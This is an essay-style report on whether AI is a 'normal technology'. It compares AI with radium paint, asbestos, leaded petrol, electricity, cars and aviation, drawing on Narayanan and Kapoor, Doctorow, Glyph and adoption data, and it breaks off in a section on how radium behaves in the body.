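# Is AI a Normal Technology? The Comparison with Radium, Leaded Petrol and Asbestos

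## The claim that AI is a normal technology, and the radium reply

Generative AI refers to computer systems that produce text, images or program code on request. Most of the systems in dispute are large language models (LLMs), the programs underneath chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains how developers make one in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. They begin with a neural network, a stack of layers that each perform mathematical operations on lists of numbers and pass the result to the layer above. They feed it text with the last word missing, the network predicts the word, and the training program adjusts the network to make the right word a little more likely next time. After a vast number of repetitions, and further training on conversations and tasks, the network can answer questions, draft letters and write software.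 An agent is a model connected to other programs so that it can search the web, run code or edit files over many steps without a person approving each one.

People disagree about how much harm AI will cause. Those who expect ordinary rules to be enough compare it to electricity and aircraft, which were dangerous but which societies learned to manage. Their critics compare it to products that were just as ordinary in their day but made people ill for years while companies sold them as useful. These products include petrol with added lead, asbestos (a fireproof mineral fibre that builders put into walls and roofs) and paint containing radium (a radioactive metal), which made watch dials glow in the dark.

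The computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (Morris (2026), in *VET*) sorts public talk about AI into hype, doom, denial and normalcy. The dispute over the radium comparison falls almost entirely within normalcy. Both sides agree that AI is a technology like others, but they disagree about how reassuring that is.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "normal"

The phrase "normal technology" comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech institute at Columbia University. They meant the claim as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They describe AI as a tool, and argue that thinking of it as a humanlike intelligence gives a false picture of its effects on society.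 They predict that those effects will be large but will arrive over decades, because organisations change slowly. And they argue that people should remain in control of AI, which in their view requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor were arguing against the idea of superintelligence, which treats AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps far more capable than any human being. They found that idea in both utopian and dystopian forecasts. Compared with superintelligence, even electricity and the internet count as normal. They expected a normal technology to have downsides like those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell concluded from their argument that laws written now against an AI catastrophe would be premature and would probably address the wrong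 problem.

Many readers took "normal" to mean "nothing much". Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) tried to correct them in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that powerful technologies from the car to social media have had social effects that nobody could predict from the technology alone, and that AI was already having such effects. Their example was "AI psychosis", the informal name for delusions that a chatbot reinforces or may help to cause, which had surprised most observers. They then restated their thesis in a weaker form, saying that a long chain of causes runs from a new AI capability to its effects on society. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, so individuals, firms and governments have many points at which they can intervene. Narayanan and Kapoor called this a very weak claim, almost a tautology, and denied that they were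 dividing technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They thought "AI as Technology" would have been a better title if it had made clear what they were arguing against.

They have kept to that position as AI has advanced. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that "normal" did not put AI in the same class as hammers and toothbrushes. He compared its scale to that of the industrial revolution, and said the framework holds unless a discontinuity intervenes, such as AI systems that improve themselves by automating AI research. In November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called advanced AI transformative, announced a new research organisation and promised that it would measure specific benefits and harms.

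The claim that AI is a normal technology does not imply that any particular use of it is safe. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) goes further, arguing that governments and firms can handle most present uses, from coding assistants to automated customer service, with established tools such as standards, audits and liability. It keeps special measures for extreme applications. This claim is much easier to dispute, because it depends on how well the established tools work. Auditors can check only for known hazards, and courts can award damages only for injuries that have been traced to their cause.

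### Doctorow's version

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and long-standing critic of technology companies, took up the phrase in March 2026 in *Three more AI psychoses*, an essay in his newsletter, Pluralistic. He links to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide, but they were arguing with people who think AI may become a superhuman agent, while he was arguing with fellow critics who think it is an exceptionally wicked product.

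Doctorow borrows the term "AI psychosis" for three mistaken beliefs: investors believe that AI will repay their investment, bosses believe that a chatbot can replace workers they want to dismiss, and critics believe that AI is abnormally terrible. He answers the critics with historical examples. William Shockley, who co-invented the silicon transistor, was a eugenicist, and IBM built the tabulating machines for Auschwitz. Unpleasant founders, bad uses and dishonest selling are nothing new, and in his view they have little bearing on what a tool is good for. He does find the investment bubble exceptional, and he blames it for most of the damage that critics attribute to the technology. If the only language models ran in a couple of large data centres at a national laboratory, he argues, hardly anyone would object to their use of water and energy. Critics who insist on AI's exceptional power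 also help its sellers, who need investors to believe the same thing.

Doctorow's positive case concerns skilled workers. Programmers have added automatic tools such as syntax checkers and debuggers to their software for decades, and many good programmers now treat AI as one more plugin. Doctorow calls someone who directs a machine for their own ends a centaur. A reverse centaur is someone whose employer has made them an attachment to the machine, working at its pace. His example is an automated soldering machine, which lets a hobbyist make repairs that are very hard to do by hand. A factory owner who buys a row of these machines can sack most of the staff and drive the rest to the limit of their endurance.

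Doctorow allows that the hobbyist may also lose the chance to train hand and eye. This would be deskilling, in which a person loses an ability, or never acquires it, because a tool does the work. He answers that workers should make these choices for themselves, and that they may have good reasons for choices that look unwise from outside. He writes of programmers who use AI, "Perhaps they won't always choose wisely, but that's normal too." He thinks skilled users learn from experience which tools to trust and when, and that it is "nuts" to deny what they report.

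Two months later he compared AI to asbestos himself. *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"*, Doctorow's summary of his forthcoming book, repeats that AI is a normal technology and, some lines later, calls it "the asbestos we are shoveling into the walls of our civilization". The two statements are consistent, because the harm he describes comes from employers and doesn't require AI to damage the person who uses it. Employers replace people with chatbots that do the job badly, the bubble bursts, someone switches the chatbots off, and by then the people who knew the work have retired or retrained.

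### Glyph's reply

A programmer who posts as Glyph on Mastodon, a social network, answered the March essay within days. He thought it made many good points and that its central phrase was misleading. By Doctorow's standard, he wrote, "radium paint was also a 'normal technology'", and he still did not want any on him, least of all in his mouth. (The women who painted watch dials with it had pointed their brushes with their lips.)

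Glyph explains in the rest of his thread why he thinks the comparison is apt. He likens AI psychosis to a decapitation in a factory, which is horrible, rare and impossible to miss. But most industrial injuries look minor. A worker gets a scrape that becomes infected, and if the worker dies, it looks like a failure to wash the cut. Glyph suspects that most harm from AI will also look minor and that people will blame the victim for it. He compares the present to the time before germ theory, when people could see that something was dangerous but could not say to whom or why. His main evidence is a magazine report of an experiment in which an AI writing aid shifted people's stated opinions even when they used none of its suggested text.

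Glyph also disputed Doctorow's appeal to experience. Doctorow had said that the skilled programmers he knew were not producing careless code for critical systems. Glyph replied that some people in their position were doing so without realizing it, much as programmers introduce bugs. He argued that LLM users' reports deserve no trust at all, "even if the LLM user is yourself", and compared the user to a pilot in fog, who has to fly by instruments. Glyph has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and runs a program that records how long he spends in each application, because his sense of time misleads him. He found from the record that he was spending far more time in LLM tools than he had noticed, most of it frustrated and wasted. He recommends that others log their hours too, and complains that as far as he knows nobody does.

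This is weak evidence. One man's time log shows only that he misjudged his own hours, and he had told his readers that he misjudges them with other software too. He also reports that respected colleagues have taken risks with LLMs that they never took with any other tool in decades of work, but this is the kind of experience he tells his readers to discount.

In a forum's copy of the thread, *I wish I could recommend this piece more*, Glyph acknowledges that his followers lean sceptical and that he follows the science only loosely, and says he would much rather be proved wrong. When a programmer in the replies described her disgust at automated code reviews, he answered that he shared the feeling and did not trust it either. He writes that every day he asks politely, "could you show me some data that indicates it's safe?", and nobody answers. He concedes that no study has shown AI to be a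 "brain poison", though he thinks a few suggest it might be, and he knows of no safety test that AI has passed.

### What the radium comparison proves

Suppose someone argues that AI is a normal technology and that people can adopt any normal technology safely with ordinary care, so they can adopt AI safely with ordinary care. The radium reply refutes the general claim about normal technologies with a single counterexample, radium paint.

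But nobody in the exchange made the general claim. Doctorow writes that being normal does not make AI good, and that he would like to throw plenty of normal things into the Sun. A commenter called cy made the same point in Glyph's thread: "Radium paint was normal. It was also terrible." In cy's view, poisoning workers and covering it up is an old abuse with known remedies, even when the poison is radioactive. The counterexample does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor either. Radium paint was a tool under human control, and its harm came from how people deployed it, which is where their account locates harm.

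The counterexample does not refute the weaker argument that most technologies people once feared proved manageable with ordinary care, so AI probably will too. On this view, radium, lead and asbestos are exceptions, and how much they should worry anyone depends on whether AI shares the features that made them exceptions. Calling AI "normal" does not settle that, because the word also covers the exceptions. The comparison is irrelevant to critics who think AI is not a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, denies the premise that Glyph and Doctorow share, and evidence about slow harm to users would do little to confirm or refute its position.

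The radium comparison does weaken Doctorow's advice to defer to skilled users. He assumes, without defending the assumption, that if the tool were harming them or their work, they would find out in time to change course. People learn well from experience when bad results come quickly and have a clear cause. A programmer who accepts faulty code from an AI model and watches the program crash an hour later learns something about the model. But if the programmer's own ability to spot faults is slowly weakening, they may not notice, because they would need that same ability to detect the loss. Drinking similarly impairs the judgement people need to tell whether they are fit to drive.

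If every good report from a user counts as a symptom, as Glyph's rule implies, then no report could count in the technology's favour, and his suspicion becomes impossible to refute. His own remedy avoids this problem, because logs, tests and comparisons between people who use a tool and people who do not could show either harm or no harm. The underlying factual dispute is whether using AI does hidden harm and whether its users can tell.

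A commenter called jackeric objected in the same thread that the comparison is too generous to AI. Jackeric wrote that asbestos is a superb insulator and lead really did help petrol engines, whereas language models fail to deliver their main benefit and are more like cheap laminate flooring, which spreads quickly, doesn't satisfy, and is a nuisance once it is down. Glyph partly disagreed, answering that all the analogies fall short because there is no good evidence that LLMs do any of these things, "just hints". Jackeric's objection is hard to reconcile with Doctorow's description of programmers who find the tool useful and keep using it. But it does distinguish products that don't work from products that work and hurt people, a difference the word "harmful" tends to blur. The materials in the historical comparison were dangerous partly because they worked so well that people wanted them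 everywhere.

### Exposure, dose, latency, burden of proof and lock-in

Five ideas from public health and the law recur in all these cases, and sunbathing illustrates the first few. *Exposure* is contact with a possible source of harm, whether or not the person chose it. A baby on a beach towel is exposed to the sun even though it didn't choose to be there. *Dose* is the amount of exposure, in the simplest case its strength multiplied by its duration, so an hour of weak morning sun may equal a few minutes at noon. The *dose-response relation* describes how harm changes as the dose grows. Some hazards cause no harm below a threshold, while others become a little riskier with every increase in dose, and people differ in how sensitive they are.

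This vocabulary fits AI imperfectly. Physicists can measure radiation in agreed units, but there is no agreed unit for contact with a chatbot. Hours of use, number of decisions handed over and intimacy of conversation are all possible measures, and they might give different answers. It is also hard to decide where exposure ends, because it includes people who may never open the program, such as a colleague who reads a machine-written report or a patient whose doctor consulted a chatbot.

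*Latency* is the time between exposure and visible harm. Sunburn appears the same evening, and people learn from it. Skin cancer may appear decades later, by which time the bather has formed the habit and passed it on to the children. Latency matters all the more when a product is spreading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the number of users doubles every year and that a harm takes five years to show. By the time the first users fall ill, thirty-two times as many people are using the product. Narayanan and Kapoor's many points of intervention are of little help during those five years, since nobody yet knows that there is anything to intervene against. They do point out that people reach new AI capabilities the moment a company releases them, whereas the internet came to most households gradually, with time to learn, so that not using AI has become something of an active choice. (They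 deny that AI is therefore changing workplaces unusually fast.)

The *burden of proof* falls on whoever must produce evidence first. A company must show regulators trial results before selling a new medicine, but it can sell a new kind of chair without first producing such evidence, and answers for it in court if the chair collapses. The line between these two approaches has moved over time. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating Social Media Safety* traces how early consumer law mostly left injured buyers to prove negligence, and how from the 1950s onwards lawmakers made producers liable for defects without proof of fault and required them to meet safety standards set in advance.

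Glyph wants evidence of safety first. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that a government needs a stronger justification than usual to restrict an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, especially if it could have invested instead in resilience, the capacity to withstand damage and recover from it. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Glyph is explaining why he declines to use a product, which a private person can do without proof, while Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about what a state may forbid to everybody. Cases where an employer or a school requires people to use AI fall between these two and are harder to judge. I think the argument for requiring evidence first is considerably stronger there than for a free adult at home.

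Their essay is also mainly about misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. One of their reasons for caution about restricting AI companies is that restrictions burden firms that did not themselves commit the harmful act. A company whose product injures people who use it as intended cannot make that argument, and the radium comparison is about such injuries. Glyph's demand also needs to be more specific. A test can show only that a stated harm, above a stated size, did not appear in a stated group over a stated time, so anyone who asks for proof of safety should say which harm they mean.

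*Lock-in* is the state in which removing a technology is harder than never installing it would have been. A household can replace a bad kettle in an afternoon, but to replace bad pipes it has to open the walls. Another participant in Glyph's thread, thinking of lead pipes and asbestos, asked why we should hurry to put AI into everything if we are unsure that it is safe. Software is easier to remove than a pipe, but the arrangements around it may not be. Doctorow's vanished workforce is an example of lock-in that involves no physical material.

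### Six questions for each case

If the label "normal" cannot distinguish the technologies for which ordinary care was enough from those that needed more, the cases have to be compared on specifics, of which these six matter most.

1. Was the benefit real? A useless product can simply go. A useful one gains defenders, and its users have honest reasons to put up with some harm.

2. How did the harm arise? It may come from ordinary use, from accidents, from deliberate misuse, or from the decisions of whoever owns the machine, as with Doctorow's factory line. Each has a different remedy, and a ban on the product is the right one less often than its critics suppose.

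3. How long did it take to show? The answer decides whether users could have learned from their own experience or needed somebody else to keep records.

4. Who was exposed without choosing? Doctorow's case for deferring to the worker who picks up a tool does not reach people who never picked it up. A reader of Glyph's thread raised a related worry: people have always influenced one another, but in many directions, while a tool in the hands of a few owners may push everyone the same way.

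5. Who held the evidence? The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest (Guest (2026), in *We've been here before!*) compares AI companies to tobacco companies and argues that they are knowingly misleading the public. She cites *Late lessons from early warnings*, a European Environment Agency collection of cases in which neglect of precaution proved costly. Dishonest advertising is one charge, though, and concealing known injuries is a graver one that needs documents to support it.

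6. Could changed practice remove the harm? This is the test of responsible adoption, the policy of using a technology now while limiting its harm through training, rules, monitoring and liability. Better wiring made household electricity safer without any change to the current, whereas no style of driving takes the lead out of leaded petrol. It also matters whose practice has to change. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* makes the case that telling users to restrain themselves is often unfair and draws attention away from the companies that introduced the risk. Glyph's infected scrape is the same complaint: the worker who failed to wash the cut gets the blame, and the machine stays as it was.

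## Electricity, cars and air travel: dangerous technologies that became ordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their original essay. People draw two conclusions from this. The first is that AI may leave institutions time to adjust, because electricity took about forty years to transform factories. The second is that AI may become much safer, because early wiring set fire to buildings and killed the men who worked on it, yet people learned to live with electricity at far lower risk. The history supports both conclusions, but for different reasons, and AI could resemble electricity in one respect and not the other.

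### From invention to diffusion

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three stages that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that consumers and businesses can use. Diffusion is the spread of those products through workplaces and households. In a World Bank talk based on the essay, Narayanan divided diffusion into early adoption by individuals and adaptation by whole organisations, industries and legal systems. Adaptation is the last step and takes the longest, according to an interview published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher.

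A different obstacle slows each stage. A model may do a task once in a demonstration and still be too unreliable to sell as a product. Individuals need time to learn what a product is good for. Organisations have to change jobs and procedures, and sometimes legislators have to change the law. Each stage also needs its own evidence. Benchmark scores measure invention, surveys measure early adoption, and only economic statistics can show adaptation. Narayanan notes, for example, that AI can pass the bar exam, but that lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

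Narayanan argues that slow adoption also slows innovation, because developers have already used most of what a model can learn from the internet and AI must increasingly learn from being used in practice. He cites self-driving cars, which took decades.

### Why one big electric motor changed little

The usual illustration of adaptation is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David made it famous in 1990, when economists were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. Light bulbs were available by 1879 and power stations by 1881. But according to the History News Network's summary of David's argument, a thoughtful observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Only 3% of homes had electric light then, according to David's figures, repeated in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. In *Computer and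 Dynamo*, David urged economists to think about computers over a similarly long period.

A nineteenth-century factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains how this arrangement determined the factory's layout and operation. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and just turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

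Manufacturers first used electric motors around 1883, and most early buyers replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through belts and shafts. The owners could now bring power by wire from a dam upriver, but the weaving floor worked as it had before.

In the 1890s engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. A manager could then stop one department while another worked late. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so the saving took less than 1% off the total.

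The larger gain came when engineers put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Individual motors often needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one, because each had to meet its own machine's peak demand, and machines in a group rarely all need full power at once. But managers could now arrange the machines in the order in which the work passed through them. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been, and builders could make the roof lighter. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These estimates came from firms that had already chosen electricity, so they may be too high. The superintendent of one locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times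 the power.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the capacity for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929. The effect on national productivity came late and suddenly. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

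Owners were slow to adopt the better factory designs mainly because their old factories still worked, and it did not pay to scrap them. Electricity from central power stations also remained expensive until the second half of the 1910s. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms the chance to build new plants, many on a single storey, around the new motors. David and Wright also give weight to changes in the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a new reason to get more from each worker and to keep experienced ones.

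An office that gives everyone a chatbot but keeps the same meetings, approvals and job descriptions is in roughly the same position as the Taftville mill. If the comparison holds, the large gains will go to organisations that rearrange their work, which most have not yet done.

AI may not follow the same course as electricity, or may follow it on a different timetable. Once Britain had begun to build a national grid, its factories electrified faster than American ones had, because they could copy methods that others had already worked out. Their productivity rose less, though, and David and Wright suspect that poorer schooling and training were part of the reason. So both the speed of adoption and the size of the gain depended on more than the motor itself. In 1999, David and Wright warned readers against using the electric motor to predict the path of the computer. They thought readers could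 conclude from the history that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge was coming, or when. The same caution applies to inferring from electricity that AI must take forty years.

### How electricity and flying became safer

Slow diffusion gave people time to make electricity safer, and fire insurers were among the first to use it, because they paid for fire damage. Underwriters in New York issued rules for electric lighting in the early 1880s, when hardly any buildings had it. In 1893 insurers sent an electrical inspector, William Merrill, to examine the wiring at the Chicago World's Fair, and the following year he founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested lamps, switches and cables and put its label on those that passed. By then several rival wiring codes were in use in the United States. Insurers, engineers and manufacturers merged them into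 the National Electrical Code of 1897, and cities and states later made it law.

Deaths in public also forced action. In October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a busy street in Manhattan, and a lunchtime crowd watched his body burn in the tangle of cables. Within months the city was cutting down dangerous overhead wires.

Most of these measures did not depend on householders being careful. A fuse melts whenever the current is too high. In the 1970s the American code began to require another device in places such as bathrooms. It compares the current flowing out with the current flowing back, and if some is missing, perhaps because it is passing through a person, it cuts the power in about a fortieth of a second. Some of the improvement came from electrification itself. As Devine notes, the old belts ran between floors through holes that let fire spread.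 Factory owners who switched to electric drive could close the holes, and many got lower insurance premiums.

Aviation regulators went further and required evidence in advance. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the US government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. Manufacturers have to show that a design meets set standards before an airline can carry passengers in it. Accident investigations then find the problems that certification missed. Under international rules, their purpose is to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame, so crews and engineers have less reason to hide their mistakes.

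The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is the classic example. Two Comets broke up in the air within three months in 1954. British investigators put the fuselage of another in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights, until the cabin split. Cracks had spread through the metal from the corner of an opening. Manufacturers could then design against a fault that none of them had fully understood.

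Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that passengers boarding a commercial flight between 1968 and 1977 had, worldwide, about a 1 in 350,000 chance of dying in an accident or attack. For 2018 to 2022, they put the risk at about 1 in 13.7 million, roughly a fortieth as high.

Aviation's safety regime has also failed badly in recent years. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US regulator had left much of the certification work to Boeing. But regulators around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second crash, because two similar accidents in five months were impossible to overlook, and flight recorders showed what the software had done.

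### Cars and tolerated harm

The car is an equally normal technology, and it still kills many people. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, counted 40,901 deaths on US roads in 2023. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1.19 million people die on the world's roads each year.

Driving in the United States has become far safer per mile. About 24 people died for every 100 million vehicle miles in 1921, about 5.5 in 1966 and 1.26 in 2023. But Americans drive so much more now that three times as many people died in 2023 as in 1921. Driving also endangers people who did not choose to drive. American drivers killed about 4,100 pedestrians in 2009 and about 7,300 in 2023.

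Some of these deaths were avoidable. About 1,600 people died on Britain's roads in 2023. The American death rate was about five times as high per person and more than twice as high per mile driven. The two countries use broadly similar technology, so much of the difference must come from roads, speeds, vehicle size and enforcement of the rules. Americans adopted only some of the safer practices available to them.

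More than twenty million cars were on American roads by the end of the 1920s, but Congress did not authorise federal safety standards for new cars until 1966. For most of that time manufacturers and officials blamed drivers, and safety campaigns focused on driving habits. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that a car's design determined whether people survived a crash, and that manufacturers had neglected it. Glyph's complaint about the factory worker with the infected scrape fits the early history of the car well.

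### Why people could learn from these accidents

In electrical fires, air crashes and road accidents, the injury follows its cause within seconds or hours, and other people can see it. An investigator can usually trace it to a particular wire, part or decision because the wreckage is still there. Insurers can therefore set premiums, courts can award damages and engineers can test repairs. Regulators can also tell whether a rule has worked by checking whether deaths fall.

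The history of the car shows that such knowledge is not enough unless somebody has both the power and a reason to act on it. Insurers lost money on every fire. Airlines could lose customers after a crash, which might kill a hundred people and fill the front pages. Road deaths, by contrast, happened one or two at a time, and they cost car manufacturers very little money as long as everyone blamed the driver.

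Cars also harmed people slowly, through the lead in their petrol. Licences, police reports and crash tests would not have detected that harm. So the good record of electricity and aviation is evidence about hazards that people notice quickly. Some AI failures, such as code that crashes at once, are also noticed quickly, but the record is much less reassuring about harms that build up unnoticed.

The timing of the rules matters too. Americans had a national wiring code in 1897, when only about one home in thirty had electric light, so most people got electricity after the rules were in place. The rules for cars came decades after driving had become common.

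### How fast is AI spreading?

The best regular figures for the United States come from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which reports a nationally representative survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In August 2026, 60.8% of these adults used generative AI, and 40.5% of employed adults used it at work. Workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using AI, which saved an estimated 2.1% of working hours.

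Use had been higher in May, when the same tracker found that 45.2% of workers used generative AI, for 6.3% of working hours, up from 40.7% of workers in November 2025 (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). One lower reading may be chance and does not show that people are giving AI up. But the August share is no higher than November's, so workplace use has not been climbing steeply either.

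Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, used the survey behind the tracker to break adoption down by occupation and task. They describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". Workers use generative AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. Use varies widely even among people with nearly the same job.

Whether AI is spreading fast depends on the measure, but it is very fast if one counts everyone who uses it at all. According to Harvard University, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that personal computers took. Electricity was slower still because someone had to run a cable to every building, whereas a chatbot reaches people through phones and computers they already own.

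The figures for working hours are harder to compare with electrification, because hours and horsepower are different measures. The 5.3% looks similar to the share of factory power that came from electric motors in 1899, and AI reached it less than four years after the release of ChatGPT, while the motor took sixteen. But David and Wright warned that such statistical resemblances are usually coincidence. It is safer to compare the 5.3% with earlier AI figures. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan put generative AI use at between 0.5 and 3.5% of working hours, to show how lightly people used it. Both 2026 figures are above that range.

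### The argument about speed

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument than the number of users, which is that AI models keep acquiring new abilities, while an electric motor in 1920 did the same job as one in 1890, only more cheaply and reliably. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the whole dispute to whether this will continue until AI can do everything that a person can. Theahura sees no reason why it should stop, and says developers could extend it by paying enough people to record themselves doing a task, then training the next model on the recordings. The tasks would include managing other AIs. If that is right, the electricity comparison no longer holds where it was most useful, in predicting slow adoption. Factories changed slowly because people had to redesign them, and an AI that could redesign an organisation might remove much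 of that delay.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that fast uptake is mostly an illusion. In their guide, they write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. Almost a year after OpenAI first released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

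They are scornful of a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Facebook, Netflix and others. Neither Facebook nor Netflix is a fair comparison, because social networks are of little use until people's friends join, and Netflix began as a paid service with few films. The chart also ends after two months, when people had mainly tried ChatGPT out of curiosity. A year later, it apparently had only 200 million users.

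Figures on AI use in risky professions can mislead in the same way. The American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor do not find this alarming, because an unreliable tool can still help catch errors, and malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation restrain careless use.

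Other observers also see little upheaval. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks society resists change more now than it did in earlier industrial revolutions. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), from the newsletter How to Think About Technology, the technology-studies scholar Lee Vinsel writes that early users show what a tool can do, others try it, and they keep it if it helps. He finds this pattern so ordinary that it is boring. He adds that when managers impose a tool on their staff, the managers are the real adopters.

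This is a persuasive account of the economy, at least for AI as people have used it so far. It does not refute theahura, whose argument concerns abilities that AI does not yet have. The "thinking" models are also an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor, who report that use of these models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched to them automatically. Part of what had looked like human slowness was a menu that people ignored, and one product update removed that barrier. A hospital's procedures or a country's labour law will be harder to change, but some obstacles to diffusion are evidently easier to remove than a multi-storey mill was to replace.

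The answer is also weaker on safety than on economics. An organisation has to rearrange its work around AI to raise productivity, but a person can be exposed to a possible harm just by using it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine adds nothing to the productivity figures but still bears any risk in full. The protections that Narayanan and Kapoor list for doctors do not cover that person, who has no professional code and no malpractice insurer. For safety, the 60.8% of adults who use AI matters at least as much as the 5.3% of working hours. By the share of adults using it, AI looks more like the car in the 1920s, which was in general use before most of the rules were written, than like household wiring in 1897.

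### The November 2026 restatement

In the latest version of the normal-technology view, Kapoor and colleagues now call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still expect institutions to set the pace of change.

Kapoor and colleagues take the obstacles to AI's potential seriously and want to change institutions to reduce them. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They accept that trials are the bottleneck and ask whether regulators could make testing faster, perhaps by doing some of it in computer simulations. Their position differs from two others. Some people take AI's potential seriously but ignore the obstacles, because they assume that a superintelligence would remove them. Many heads of AI companies think this way, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who therefore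 concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people understand the obstacles well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want AI to fit around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions need reform as well as respect, and aviation shows why. Their guide points out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by failing to modernise it have become obvious. The caution that makes flying safe can also keep old equipment in service long after it should have been replaced.

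Their new research organisation, STABL, will also examine AI that automates AI research, the discontinuity that Narayanan said could upset the framework. In a first test, AI agents wrote research papers and expert reviewers rejected them. Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended work such as writing papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because one round of rejections is weak evidence of how next year's agents will perform.

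They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want to make it central, mainly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, someone will eventually misuse one, even if developers train their own models well and governments try to keep dangerous ones out of the wrong hands. Narayanan had argued in his World Bank talk that attempts to restrict access make the eventual shock more sudden, and that many of the proposed defences would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. The guide adds a reason that applies to everyday harms as well as catastrophes: nobody can predict AI's social effects, so institutions must be able to react to whatever happens.

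Electrical safety partly supports this. Engineers who put fuses in houses assumed that faults would happen and limited the damage. But a fuse responds to a current that is too high at that moment. Nobody can build an equivalent for an injury that takes ten years to appear unless someone has kept records in the meantime.

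## Radium: watch dials, tonics and the delay before harm was recognised

Radium injured people years after they had taken it in, and most of them felt well in the meantime. Records of these cases are unusually good because physicists learned to measure how much radium each person carried. Manufacturers sold radium mainly in luminous dials, which were useful and which factories learned to make with far less danger, and in tonics, which did not help their buyers and could not be drunk safely.

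### What radium does inside the body

Radium belongs to the same chemical family as calcium, so the body builds some of it into bone. According to Rowland (1994), in *Radium in Humans*, a history of the American research by a former director of its main centre, about a fifth of the radium that a person swallows enters the blood. Most of that soon leaves again. In the early 1930s doctors at Elgin State Hospital in Illinois injected known amounts into psychiatric patients, mainly people with schizophrenia, as a treatment. Later measurements of these patients gave a formula for what remains:

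R = 0.54 × t^(−0.52)

Here R is the fraction still in the body after t days. The formula gives about 2.5% after one year and 0.4% after forty. The remainder stays in the skeleton for life. People with small amounts of radium lost it somewhat faster.

Radium-226, the most common form, has a half-life of 1,600 years, so its radioactivity barely falls in a human lifetime. When one of its atoms decays, it emits an alpha particle, a heavy fragment that travels less than a tenth of a millimetre through tissue and damages the cells in its path. The dead outer layer of skin stops alpha particles from outside the body, but radium in bone releases them close to living cells.

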